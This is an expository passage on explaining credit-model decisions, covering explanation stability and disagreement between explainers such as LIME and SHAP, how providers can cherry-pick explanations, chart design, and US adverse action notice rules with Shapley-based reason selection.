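Suppose the lender requires 90% confidence that the stability rate is at least 90%, and draws 150 samples for each explanation. Under the formula from Jin and colleagues, an explanation passes only if all 150 additions preserve the decision, so one with a true stability rate of 99% would fail 78% of the time. An exact binomial calculation gives the same confidence even if up to nine additions change the decision, and that explanation would almost always pass. The choice of formula alone could therefore send thousands of good explanations to staff unnecessarily.

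In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) present a system that learns from labelled examples to score the quality of explanations but does not certify them. If the score is too low, the system withholds both the explanation and the prediction. A higher threshold lets through fewer poor explanations but leaves people with more decisions to make.

The system scored a random good explanation above a random bad one 67% of the time on a breast cancer data set and 99% of the time on COMPAS, the lowest and highest results. Guessing would give 50%. Using the model's confidence in its prediction instead worked poorly, with 58% on income data and only 24% on sleep data, where the model tended to be more confident when the explanation was bad. The system's results are probably too favourable, because two of its inputs, faithfulness and stability, also helped to determine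 which explanations counted as good. The tests also used simulated human judgements.

Spending more computing time on difficult cases can reduce the number of explanations withheld. *Selective Explanations* (2024) describes a method that predicts which inputs will get a poor explanation from a fast explainer, then improves those explanations with extra runs of the model. In tests on language models and tabular data, the method improved the worst explanations. A lender could try the fast explainer first, add the extra runs if needed, and involve staff only if neither result passed.

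An applicant whose explanation is withheld has to wait to find out what to correct, contest or change. If the lender withholds the decision too, people it would have approved also wait for their money. These delays may fall more heavily on one group. Suppose the lender refuses 50,000 applicants, 10% of them self-employed. If 5% of the 50,000 get no certificate, and half of those 2,500 people are self-employed, a quarter of the self-employed have to wait, compared with fewer than 3% of everyone else. The lender's draft criterion already counts a missing explanation as a failure and sets a separate limit for the self-employed, so withholding explanations would not help the lender pass.

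## Choosing which explanations to show and how to display them

Readers see only a selection of what an explainer can produce. The lender chooses which cases to show as examples, which explainer to run, which settings and reference input to give it, and how many features to display. Any of these choices can hide a bad explanation, even if every published number is correct.

### Picking representative cases

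An auditor who wants to judge a whole model can't read 50,000 explanations. Submodular pick, which Ribeiro and colleagues proposed along with LIME, selects a few cases that together show the features the model seems to use most. Let $W_{ij}$ be the absolute size of feature $j$'s coefficient in the explanation of case $i$. The importance of a feature and the coverage of a set of cases $V$ are

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}},\qquad c(V)=\sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[W_{ij}>0 \text{ for some } i\in V\big]\,I_j$$

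Coverage is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one chosen explanation. The algorithm repeatedly adds the case that raises coverage most, until it reaches the number of cases the reader has time for. Finding the best set is computationally intractable in general, but this shortcut always achieves at least 63% of the best coverage. The algorithm needs a LIME explanation for every case, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that this can take a lot of computation.

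Suppose the lender has explanations for 1,000 refused applicants. Each names two features, and every coefficient has a size of 1.

| Features in the explanation | Applicants | Coverage added | Order of picking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income and credit history | 576 | 48.6 | First |
| Debts and missed payments | 400 | 40.0 | Second |
| Income and time in job | 16 | 4.0 | Third |
| Income and branch code | 4 | 2.0 | Fourth |
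| Income and credit history, with the wrong sign for income | 4 | 0 | |

A reader with time for only two cases chosen by submodular pick sees 94% of the total importance but never learns that the branch code affected anyone. A reader with time for four does learn this, whereas four random cases would reveal it only 1.6% of the time. Submodular pick is therefore quite good at finding a rare feature if the reader has time for enough cases.

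However, the algorithm can miss the four wrong explanations in the last row, because they name the same features as the 576 above them and it ignores signs. Once it has picked an ordinary case with income and credit history, the faulty ones add no new features, no matter how many cases the reader can look at. An explanation that leaves out the feature that mattered most is just as hard to find this way, because the algorithm uses only the explanations and never checks them against the model.

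Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on a common fault. They compared two classifiers that separate Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. One relied on accidental clues such as the word "Posting", which occurs in 22% of the training posts. It was more accurate than the other on the original test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on religious and atheist websites (57.3% against 69.0%). People recruited online read explanations of six posts, with six words each, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. With randomly picked LIME explanations, 75% chose correctly, and submodular pick raised that share considerably. The result supports using the method to understand typical behaviour, but it does not show whether the method would reveal a fault that appears in only four explanations out of 1,000.

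### How often explainers disagree

Suppose the invented lender switches to a model with four features and explains one refusal with both LIME and SHAP. A negative credit means the feature counted against the applicant.

| Feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| Missed payments | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Credit history | +0.10 | −0.12 |
| Time in job | −0.04 | +0.02 |

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies what would count as a disagreement between two such lists. Twenty-one mentioned different top features, 19 different signs, 18 a different order among the top features, and 16 a different order between particular features they cared about, such as salary and credit score. Twenty-four said that the numbers themselves are not comparable between methods.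 Krishna and colleagues turned the answers into six measures. The table shows these measures for the two lists, using the top three features for the first four measures and all four features for the other two.

| Measure | What it calculates | LIME and SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that are on both lists | 1.00 |
| Rank agreement | Share on both lists in the same position | 0.33 |
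| Sign agreement | Share on both lists with the same sign | 0.67 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two rankings by size | 0.80 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0.83 |

Depending on the measure, the lender could report perfect agreement or agreement on only a third of the features. The result also depends on how many features are listed. If the lists stop at two, LIME lists income and missed payments while SHAP lists income and credit history, and feature agreement drops to 0.50.

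Krishna and colleagues then compared six explainers on two tabular data sets, COMPAS and German credit applications, and on news articles and photographs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1 among the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored patches, but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

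Some of these figures need a comparison with chance. The COMPAS data have seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five, so any two lists must share at least three, and two random lists would have an average feature agreement of 0.71. The relatively high feature agreement on COMPAS is therefore weak evidence that the explainers agree. For the news articles, the top 11 words are about a quarter of a text, and random lists would have a rank agreement of only about 0.02.

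Explainers tended to disagree more on data with more features, and at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to explain correctly, so different explainers may produce different false explanations. But explainers can also disagree when all of them are right, as SHAP and integrated gradients did for the applicant with £30,000 and nine years of history. Plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed closely with gradient times input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. We would expect this from their formulas, because only the second pair multiply gradients by the feature's value or by its distance from a reference input.

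### How practitioners choose between explanations

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions. When participants saw a disagreement, they could pick one explanation or say it depends. They picked SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient times input in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and 23% concerned the suitability of LIME and SHAP for tabular data.

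Another 32% of the reasons were that one explanation matched the participant's intuition better. Choosing explanations this way is risky because it can hide a model's flaws. One participant was suspicious of an explanation because it gave weight only to age and race. If the model does rely on race, an auditor needs to know that, and rejecting the explanation would hide it. Similarly, the students in the wolf and husky study would not have learned that the model relied on snow if someone had first removed every explanation that looked odd.

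The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of responses described an arbitrary rule for settling disagreements or no way of settling them. It comes from the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had a personal rule, five didn't know what to do, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The finding is still worrying, but the sample is too small to give a precise estimate for the whole profession. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 98%.

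Developers can also try to prevent explainers from disagreeing. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explainers part of the model's training objective. Users then see more consistent explanations, but explainers that agree can both be wrong. *XALIGN* (2026) instead treats disagreement as informative and provides a tool for comparing different kinds of explanation of the same model side by side.

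For the lender's applicant, testing the model directly is better than taking a vote among explanation methods or relying on a favourite one. Suppose replacing the applicant's short credit history with that of a typical approved applicant raises the score by 0.10. The short history then counted against the applicant, so LIME's plus sign is wrong if readers take it to show the direction of the effect.

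### The freedom this gives a provider

A lender may prefer one explanation over another. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes three ways to get a preferred explanation without altering the model or the data. The lender can switch to another explainer, change the settings or software of the same explainer, or exploit randomness by choosing among several outputs or rerunning the explainer until it produces a convenient one. If LIME ranks a harmless feature first in only 5% of runs, 59 runs give a 95% chance of at least one such result.

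They illustrate the choice with one refused applicant from an Australian credit data set and nine counterfactual methods, one of which found no answer. Three of the others were quite different:

- SEDC changed only whether the applicant had a bank account.
- DiCE changed only the applicant's other investments, from 0 to 24.
- WIT changed all 14 features, including sex.

Goethals and colleagues conclude that a provider could get any feature into the explanation by switching methods, and they cite a larger comparison that found the same freedom across several data sets and models. For this applicant, however, the conclusion holds only because of WIT, since no other method's explanation changed sex, time at the bank, liabilities or the account reference. A provider that wanted to mention one particular feature might also have had to list 13 others with it. Leaving a feature out is easier, because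 DiCE lets the user specify which features it may change. A lender that removes sex and race from that list will never receive a counterfactual from DiCE that mentions them.

The provider could be trying to hide discrimination or a faulty product, or to discourage unwanted applicants by telling one group to adjust the loan amount slightly and another to double its income. Goethals and colleagues add profit as a third motive. For example, an employer could reject a candidate for not knowing Python and show an advertisement for a Python course beside the explanation. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the paper gives no evidence of how often companies do this. Having several explanations can also help people. A developer looking for a fault benefits from several views of the model, and an applicant may welcome a choice between two realistic ways to qualify.

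In the short term, Goethals and colleagues want regulation to require full disclosure of the method and its settings. In the longer term, they propose agreed standards, independent auditors, and more use of transparent models where the stakes are high. Disclosure makes it harder to switch methods between applicants, but it doesn't stop a provider from rerunning LIME 59 times with the same published settings. To prevent that, the provider would also have to fix the random seed, the number that determines the explainer's random draws, before seeing any results.

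### One list in several displays

The lender's LIME explanation can look sound or suspicious depending on how the lender plots it. Suppose that across 20 runs, LIME's attribution to credit history stays between +0.08 and +0.12, while its attribution to time in job ranges from −0.12 to +0.04. Suppose also that a second applicant's attributions are exactly a hundredth of the first applicant's, even though giving the second applicant a typical approved applicant's income would raise their score by 0.20. A surrogate can be this flat when LIME fits it over far too wide a neighbourhood.

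These explanations contain three faults, and the table shows which displays reveal them.

| Display | Wrong sign for credit history | Uncertain sign for time in job | Second applicant's credits far too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top two features, bars scaled to each list's own maximum | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| All features, absolute values, own maximum | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| All features with signs, own maximum | Noticeable | Hidden | Hidden |
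| All features with signs, common scale | Noticeable | Hidden | Visible |
| As above, with the range over 20 runs | Noticeable | Visible | Visible |
| As above, with the model's response to changing each feature | Visible | Visible | Visible |

The top-two list leaves out credit history. A note that the remaining features account for 30% of the total credit, ignoring signs, would at least make it clear that something is missing. Which features make the list also depends on how the application form divides up information. Suppose salary and tax deduction get credits of 0.25 each because they always occur together, and savings get 0.30. A list of one feature would show savings. If the form had combined salary and tax deduction into a single feature with a credit of 0.50, the list would show that feature instead.

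If the chart shows absolute values, the bar for credit history has the right length, but the reader can't see that its direction is wrong. Signed values might lead a reader who knows that the applicant's history is short to wonder why it appears to have helped. This is only a hint, and many applicants would miss it because they don't know what a normal history looks like.

Scaling each chart to its own maximum gives both applicants identical bars, at 100%, 60%, 50% and 20% of the full width. On a common scale, the second chart is almost empty, which correctly shows that the explanation accounts for almost nothing. Saliency maps have the same problem if the software always makes the strongest pixel bright red. But if another applicant has a credit of −0.90, a common scale shrinks the first applicant's longest bar to 22% of the width, so the lender should print the numbers beside the bars.

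The error range shows that LIME doesn't give a consistent sign for time in job. But it makes the wrong sign for credit history look more reliable, because LIME gives nearly the same wrong answer every time. A range over repeated runs measures only the effect of random sampling, and the lender should label it that way. Only the last display reliably shows that the credit history sign is wrong, because it compares the explanation with what the model does.

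A display with all this information would be hard for most applicants to use. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an experiment with 100 participants in which longer explanations slowed people down and made them less satisfied. This is a good reason to give applicants a short list, but it doesn't justify giving the auditor the same list.

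### Information that readers may not see

People can miss evidence even in a complete display. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations are poor at revealing false clues nobody suspects. In response, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) asked in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* whether the explanations lacked the information or readers had overlooked it.

They used two sets of simple computer-generated images of shapes. In one class of images they planted a small square, a vertical stripe or random noise. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it. They trained this classifier on 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each kind, using new images. The explainer's score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing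 would give 0.5.

The table shows the scores for integrated gradients. "Unrelated images" are images from other classes that contain no artefact, where a person would have the least reason to suspect anything.

| Artefact | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, unrelated images | 3D shapes, all images | 3D shapes, unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
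| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

For the 3D shapes, the classifier could nearly always detect from one heatmap whether the network relied on the artefact, even when the image didn't contain it. An explainer that lists influential training images scored between 0.68 and 0.89 over all images. One that extracts concepts such as shape was usually the worst, at 0.57 to 0.74.

Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain a lot of information about false clues, often in a form people can't perceive. Their evidence for the claim about perception is weaker, because the experiment had no human participants and the researchers relied on their own judgment that the heatmaps showed no obvious sign of a problem. The claim is still plausible, partly because explanations made people only slightly more cautious in the user study by Adebayo and colleagues.

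The classifier also had a large advantage over a developer with one model and no labelled comparisons. It had learned from 140 correctly labelled networks, half of which relied on the artefact in question. It could have used any consistent difference between the two kinds of network, even one unrelated to the artefact. The method might help a company that trains many similar models screen them for a known fault, but the results don't show that it would find a new fault.

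The study also casts doubt on the similarity scores that Adebayo and colleagues used, because a worthless explanation can score highly. When Cardozo and colleagues replaced ideal heatmaps with pure noise, the score for highlighting a known artefact fell only from 1.00 to 0.97, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.51.

### The fraud-detection experiment

Most studies of whether explanations help people use simplified tasks. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on the real work of three professional fraud analysts at an online retailer. A random forest scores each purchase's fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves purchases with low scores and declines those with high ones. Analysts mostly review purchases scoring between 500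 and 617, which they can approve, decline or send to a senior colleague.

The analysts reviewed 500 past purchases in each of seven conditions. They saw the purchase data alone, then the data with the model's score, and then the data and score with one of five kinds of explanation. Three kinds came from real explainers, namely LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for decision trees), and TreeInterpreter (another tree method). The other two were controls that listed randomly chosen features or irrelevant ones, such as the last digits of the customer's internet address. Each real explanation showed the six features with the largest absolute credits, in green if they pointed away from fraud and in red if they pointed towards it.

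The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. Blocking a legitimate purchase cost 0.8 times its value, because the customer might not return, and approving a fraudulent one cost three times its value. The times in the table include ten minutes for each purchase sent to a senior colleague.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
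| Data only | 9.5% | 79 s | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 82.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 80.9% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 83.2% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 s | 82.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 s | 81.2% |

The score made analysts faster and more accurate, although it didn't significantly reduce lost revenue. The explanations didn't significantly improve any of the analysts' decisions. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed analysts down by about 16 and 14 seconds per purchase, respectively. Part of the delay came from analysts sending more purchases to senior colleagues, which accounts for about 6 of TreeSHAP's 16 seconds.

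Analysts were nevertheless sure of their decisions over 10 percentage points more often with real explanations than with the score alone. Random and irrelevant features didn't raise their confidence in the same way, so they could tell good-looking explanations from bad ones. But their decisions were about equally good with both. An explanation that increases confidence without improving decisions could do real harm when it is wrong.

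An earlier study by some of the same researchers, with the same three analysts, had found that explanations improved accuracy. Half the purchases in that study were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the new experiment and in the analysts' normal work. The earlier study also treated all mistakes as equally costly and didn't let analysts pass difficult cases on.

The new experiment is more realistic, but it can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Only about 75 of the 500 purchases in each condition were fraudulent. Analysts caught 49% of the fraud with the score alone and 38% with TreeSHAP, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The conditions also came in a fixed order. TreeSHAP was the first explanation the analysts saw, so unfamiliarity may have caused part of the delay. Practice at the task is unlikely to explain it, since practice should have made them faster.

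The analysts wanted explanations to show the relevant purchase details and how the highlighted features had related to past decisions. A loan officer who reads a generated narrative or a judge who sees a pretrial risk score may have different needs. But a lender that expects SHAP to improve its staff's decisions should test whether it does, because accurate attributions alone don't guarantee better decisions.

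### A protocol for showing explanations

Before the lender looks at any results, it should write down the explainer and its software version, the settings, the reference input, the random seed, the number of features to print and the scale of the charts. If it later changes any of these, it should publish the results from before and after the change.

The report to auditors should then present three separate sets of cases. A few chosen by submodular pick show what typical explanations look like. An equal number of random cases show what an applicant can expect to receive, and the worst cases under the written criterion show how badly the explainer can fail. Each set should be labeled, because four terrible explanations suggest a more common problem if they are four random cases than if they are the worst of 1,000. The lender should print the overall failure rate beside the cases.

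The last part of the report covers disagreement between explainers. The lender runs a second explainer on the same sample and reports how often the two give different top features or opposite signs. It reports this rate for each subgroup in the criterion, alongside the rate expected by chance. It then checks both explanations against the model for a random sample of the disagreements. It should also check some of the agreements, since both explainers can make the same mistake.

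One objection is that conflicting explanations will confuse people. Bove and colleagues cite user studies in which disagreement between explainers confused users and lowered their trust. As a result, some rejected the system or picked an explanation for poor reasons, such as the method's popularity. An applicant who receives one list attributing a rejection to income and another attributing it to credit history cannot check either.

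Other evidence is more favourable. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), people judged reviews with the help of a model that was wrong about eight of them. Participants who also saw an explanation for the opposite answer agreed with the model's mistakes less often, and their overall accuracy didn't fall significantly. They trusted the model less, which was reasonable given its errors. However, those explanations supported different answers, while LIME and SHAP give different reasons for the same answer. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) found that if an explanation of one prediction or of the whole model was confusing, seeing the other as well made understanding more likely. Those explanations complemented each other, so the result is weak evidence about contradictory ones.

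None of these experiments tested what applicants do with two conflicting lists of reasons. Until someone tests this, the lender should show the disagreements to auditors and to staff who can run the model, and give each applicant one explanation that it has checked. It can still suggest several changes to the applicant, such as a higher income or a smaller loan, as long as it has used the model to confirm that each would change the decision.

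## Explaining credit denials

A US lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its main reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. The same duty applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. Lenders call the resulting letter an adverse action notice. Congress introduced the duty in 1976 to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct mistakes or apply again with a better chance, according to Shanklin and colleagues in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

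### What a US notice must contain

Regulation B, administered by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), puts the duty into practice. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official interpretation of the notice rules, a lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give specific principal reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system may list only factors the system scored, and must include every factor that was a principal reason. The CFPB doesn't set a fixed number of reasons, but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

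The notice can list a factor such as "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. But the lender must name the real factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant would see no connection with creditworthiness. If one fact, such as a bankruptcy, leads to automatic refusal, the notice must name that fact.

The reasons a lender gives must also come from the stage of the process that the applicant failed. If a model refuses the application, the reasons come from the model. If the application passes the model but staff refuse it, the reasons come from the staff review. If the model's result is inconclusive and staff refuse the application, the reasons come from both. A separate law requires lenders to disclose up to four key factors behind a credit score they used, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries. Copying that list into the notice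 isn't enough, because the factors that lowered a credit score may not be the reasons for the refusal.

The CFPB gives two example methods for choosing the reasons and accepts any other that produces substantially similar results. In the first example, the lender finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for applicants at or just above the pass mark. In the second, the lender uses the average for all applicants instead. The two methods can produce different notices, as an invented scorecard shows.

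| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average for all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 10 | 25 | 15 | 28 | 18 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 20 | 30 | 10 | 42 | 22 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 15 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 20 |

If the lender can list only two reasons, the first method selects credit history and the share of credit in use, while the second selects the share of credit in use and inquiries. The CFPB accepts both methods, but both assume that each factor earns its own points. In the invented lender's model, the score depends on the smaller of income and credit history, so neither factor has its own points to compare with an average.

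### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that lenders using complex algorithms had the same duty as other lenders to give accurate reasons. It withdrew both in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the withdrawal left the statute and the official interpretation in place, so a lender still can't excuse a vague notice by saying its model is too complicated to explain.

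In April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that made larger changes to Regulation B. The rule removed the "effects test", under which a seemingly neutral policy could count as discrimination if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report to Congress from the federal audit office, gives the effective date as 21 July 2026.

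The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) did not change the notice duty. It amends sections 1002.4, 1002.6, 1002.8 and 1002.15, but not section 1002.9, which contains the notice requirements. The CFPB also states in the Federal Register text that the rule imposes no new or revised disclosure requirements. Under the amended commentary, lenders must still notify people they reject for a special credit programme.

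The rest of the rule is contested. The National Consumer Law Center objects that it destroys the agency's fair-lending enforcement (*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the statute (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

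The rule still prohibits a lender from using a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for a protected characteristic if the lender designed or applied it with the intent to advantage or disadvantage people based on that characteristic. This may be the part of the rule most relevant to explanations, because a notice could help expose such a criterion by accurately naming it, or help hide it by naming a harmless factor instead.

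### Comparing a refused applicant with an approved one

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons for a denial when a model's factors interact (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022, *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*). They compare the refused applicant with a reference input that the model would approve, then divide the difference between the two predictions among the factors. The bank later applied for a patent on the procedure.

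The model predicts a probability of default $p$, and the calculation uses the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so a higher number means a riskier applicant. The contributions are Baseline Shapley values, which are computed as in SHAP except that an absent factor takes the approved reference's value instead of an average over other people.

Using an approved applicant as the reference changes the explanation for the invented lender. When the reference was zero for both income and history, the applicant with an income of £30,000 and nine years of credit history received a credit of 0.15 for each. Suppose the reference is instead the typical approved applicant, who has an income of £70,000, eight years of history and a score of 0.90. Reducing the income to £30,000 lowers the score by 0.40 with either length of history, and changing the history from eight years to nine has no effect. Income therefore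 accounts for the whole shortfall, and a notice would correctly name income alone.

The procedure needs only the model's predictions, but it needs one for every combination of applicant and reference values. Five factors require 32 predictions and 20 require about a million, which Nair and colleagues consider manageable. For larger models, they recommend combining related measures into a few groups. Grouping also avoids some impossible combinations, such as an applicant with several overdue accounts but nothing overdue.

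The demonstration uses simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with ten measures for each. The model rejects applicants whose default probability is above 25%. The reference is set to the 75th percentile of every measure, with length of credit history reversed so that a higher value means a shorter history. Its default probability is only 1.6%. The table shows the contributions for two rejected applicants, whose default probabilities are 29.4% and 85.8%.

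| Group of measures | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 | 1.785 |
| Overdue accounts | 0 | 4.476 |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 | 0 |
| Balances owed | 0.126 | −0.328 |
| Share of credit in use | 0.018 | −0.018 |

The first applicant's notice would list credit history and inquiries, and the second's would list overdue accounts and credit history. Without grouping, a four-reason notice would have given the second applicant nearly the same reason three times, because three of that applicant's four largest contributions were different measures of overdue debt.

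The lender has to calculate the group's contribution directly. The second applicant's three separate contributions for overdue debt add up to 4.546, but the group's contribution is 4.476. The gap is small here, but *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that adding up ordinary SHAP values does not generally give a group's value. The paper also notes that if a group covering card debt has a high contribution, the lender still doesn't know whether the reason is a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

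### Choosing the approved reference

A cut-off of 25% corresponds to log-odds of −1.10. The first applicant's log-odds are −0.88, so this person missed approval by only 0.22. But the contributions account for the full difference of 3.24 between the applicant and the reference, whose log-odds are −4.12. About 93% of that difference lies between the cut-off and the reference, and the applicant didn't need to make up that part to be approved.

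Credit history ranks first because the applicant's is much shorter than the reference's, but a few months without inquiries might have been enough for approval. Nair and colleagues found little interaction between inquiries and the other measures, so removing the effect of the inquiries would cut the default probability to roughly 11%, well below the cut-off. The notice would list both factors without showing that changing the second alone was enough and probably much quicker.

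Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the cut-off, because the notice is supposed to show where the applicant fell short of approval. The CFPB's first example also uses such a reference, people at or just above the pass mark. Nair and colleagues allow this but are cautious about using the nearest approvable point, because its position depends on a model estimated from limited data and a reference that differs for each applicant is harder to explain to customers.

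Using a sample of real applicants who only just passed would meet both objections fairly well. The lender could calculate contributions against each of them and average the results. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* also describes this form of averaging. If the model simply adds up points for separate factors, the averages are exactly the shortfalls in the CFPB's first example. Comparing against a made-up applicant with the mean value of each measure would not always give those shortfalls, and no real person might have that combination of values.

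Nair and colleagues also want the model's risk estimates to move in the direction experts expect. For example, the estimate should never fall when the number of overdue accounts rises. Otherwise a notice can give a reason that looks absurd. This is good advice, though it can't cover factors whose effect has no obvious direction. In their example, the second applicant's total debt was far above the reference's, but it counted slightly in the applicant's favour.

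Their objection to models whose predictions change in steps, such as decision trees and many traditional scorecards, is less convincing. They argue that two nearly identical applicants on either side of a step can receive different predictions, and that no lender could justify this to the person refused. But any approval cut-off has the same effect. A lender with a 25% cut-off refuses an applicant whose default probability is 25.1% and approves one at 24.9%, even if the model's predictions change smoothly.

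### When the largest contributions omit the most useful reasons

Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which Baseline Shapley leaves out the two factors that an applicant would benefit most from improving. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Overdue accounts add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The applicant has all four problems, while the reference has none of them.

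| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in log-odds if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Overdue accounts | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The first two factors split the joint effect of 4 equally, 2 each, as income and credit history did in SHAP's explanation for the invented lender. A notice with room for two reasons therefore names overdue accounts and inquiries. But correcting just one of the first two factors would remove the entire joint effect. If a card company had reported the applicant's balance incorrectly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

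A lender could reasonably defend the Shapley ranking by arguing that the principal reasons are the factors with the largest shares of the total difference between the applicant and the reference. The Shapley contributions add up to that difference, 9.5, while the individual effects add up to 13.5 because they count the joint effect twice. The CFPB also doesn't require a notice to state how much each factor mattered, or to rank reasons by what the applicant could gain from changing them.

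The Shapley notice is also more useful to an applicant who corrects everything it lists. Correcting overdue accounts and inquiries lowers the log-odds by 5.5. Correcting credit history and use of credit lowers them by only 4, because the second correction adds nothing after the first. The best pair is overdue accounts and either credit history or use of credit, which lowers the log-odds by 7, but neither ranking selects it.

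Ranking by individual effects can also fail in the opposite way, by missing factors that matter. Suppose a model adds a penalty of 4 if the applicant has either overdue accounts or heavy use of credit, and this applicant has both. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor has an individual effect of zero. Shapley values give each factor 2, which at least shows that both matter.

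Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice conflict and that the law doesn't resolve the conflict. But a lender can do better than use one ranking for every case. In their example, it could list all four reasons, since the CFPB objects only to listing more than four. With a longer list of factors, it could check whether correcting any single factor would lead to approval and, if so, include that factor in the notice.

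The lender could also combine credit history and use of credit into one group, which would then get the full 4 and rank first. However, Nair and colleagues group correlated measures, and these two may not be correlated. Changing the groups after seeing the result would also give the lender another way to influence which reasons appear.

### What an audit of a credit model measured

Besides Wells Fargo's procedure, Shanklin and colleagues mention tools from companies such as Upstart, Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, but they found less detail about how these tools choose the reasons for a denial. In 2023 FinRegLab, a US research organisation, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess to test such tools for consumer lending. They assessed the disclosed reasons by different criteria from Shanklin and colleagues, so a tool's rank in those tests would not show how it handles joint effects like the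 one above.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained an ensemble of five credit models on a public set of 32,581 loan applications. They explained its predictions with SHAP and LIME, then had a language model turn the results into prose.

SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently, and LIME's top feature was only eleventh for SHAP. Two random lists of ten from the model's 17 features would share about six, so sharing eight is only modest agreement. Pratama and Tseng nevertheless averaged the two methods' scores to choose what to tell the language model, although the average of two conflicting rankings doesn't measure what either method was designed to measure.

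They also grouped 100 applicants into five clusters and measured how much the explanations varied within each. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 1.15. They concluded that similar applicants receive materially different explanations.

This figure is weak evidence for that conclusion. Clusters average about 20 people, so two members could still have quite different incomes or debts, and a faithful explainer should give them different explanations. A coefficient of variation can also be high just because the mean is close to zero. Credits of 0.30 and 0.33 differ by 0.03, as do credits of 0.02 and −0.01, but the coefficient is about 0.05 for the first pair and 3 for the second.

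The model itself was also unstable. Changing its inputs by about 1% moved the predicted probability by 7.8 percentage points on average, and by as much as 33 points. When predictions change this much, faithful explanations should change too, so some of the variation in the explanations may come from the model rather than the explainer.

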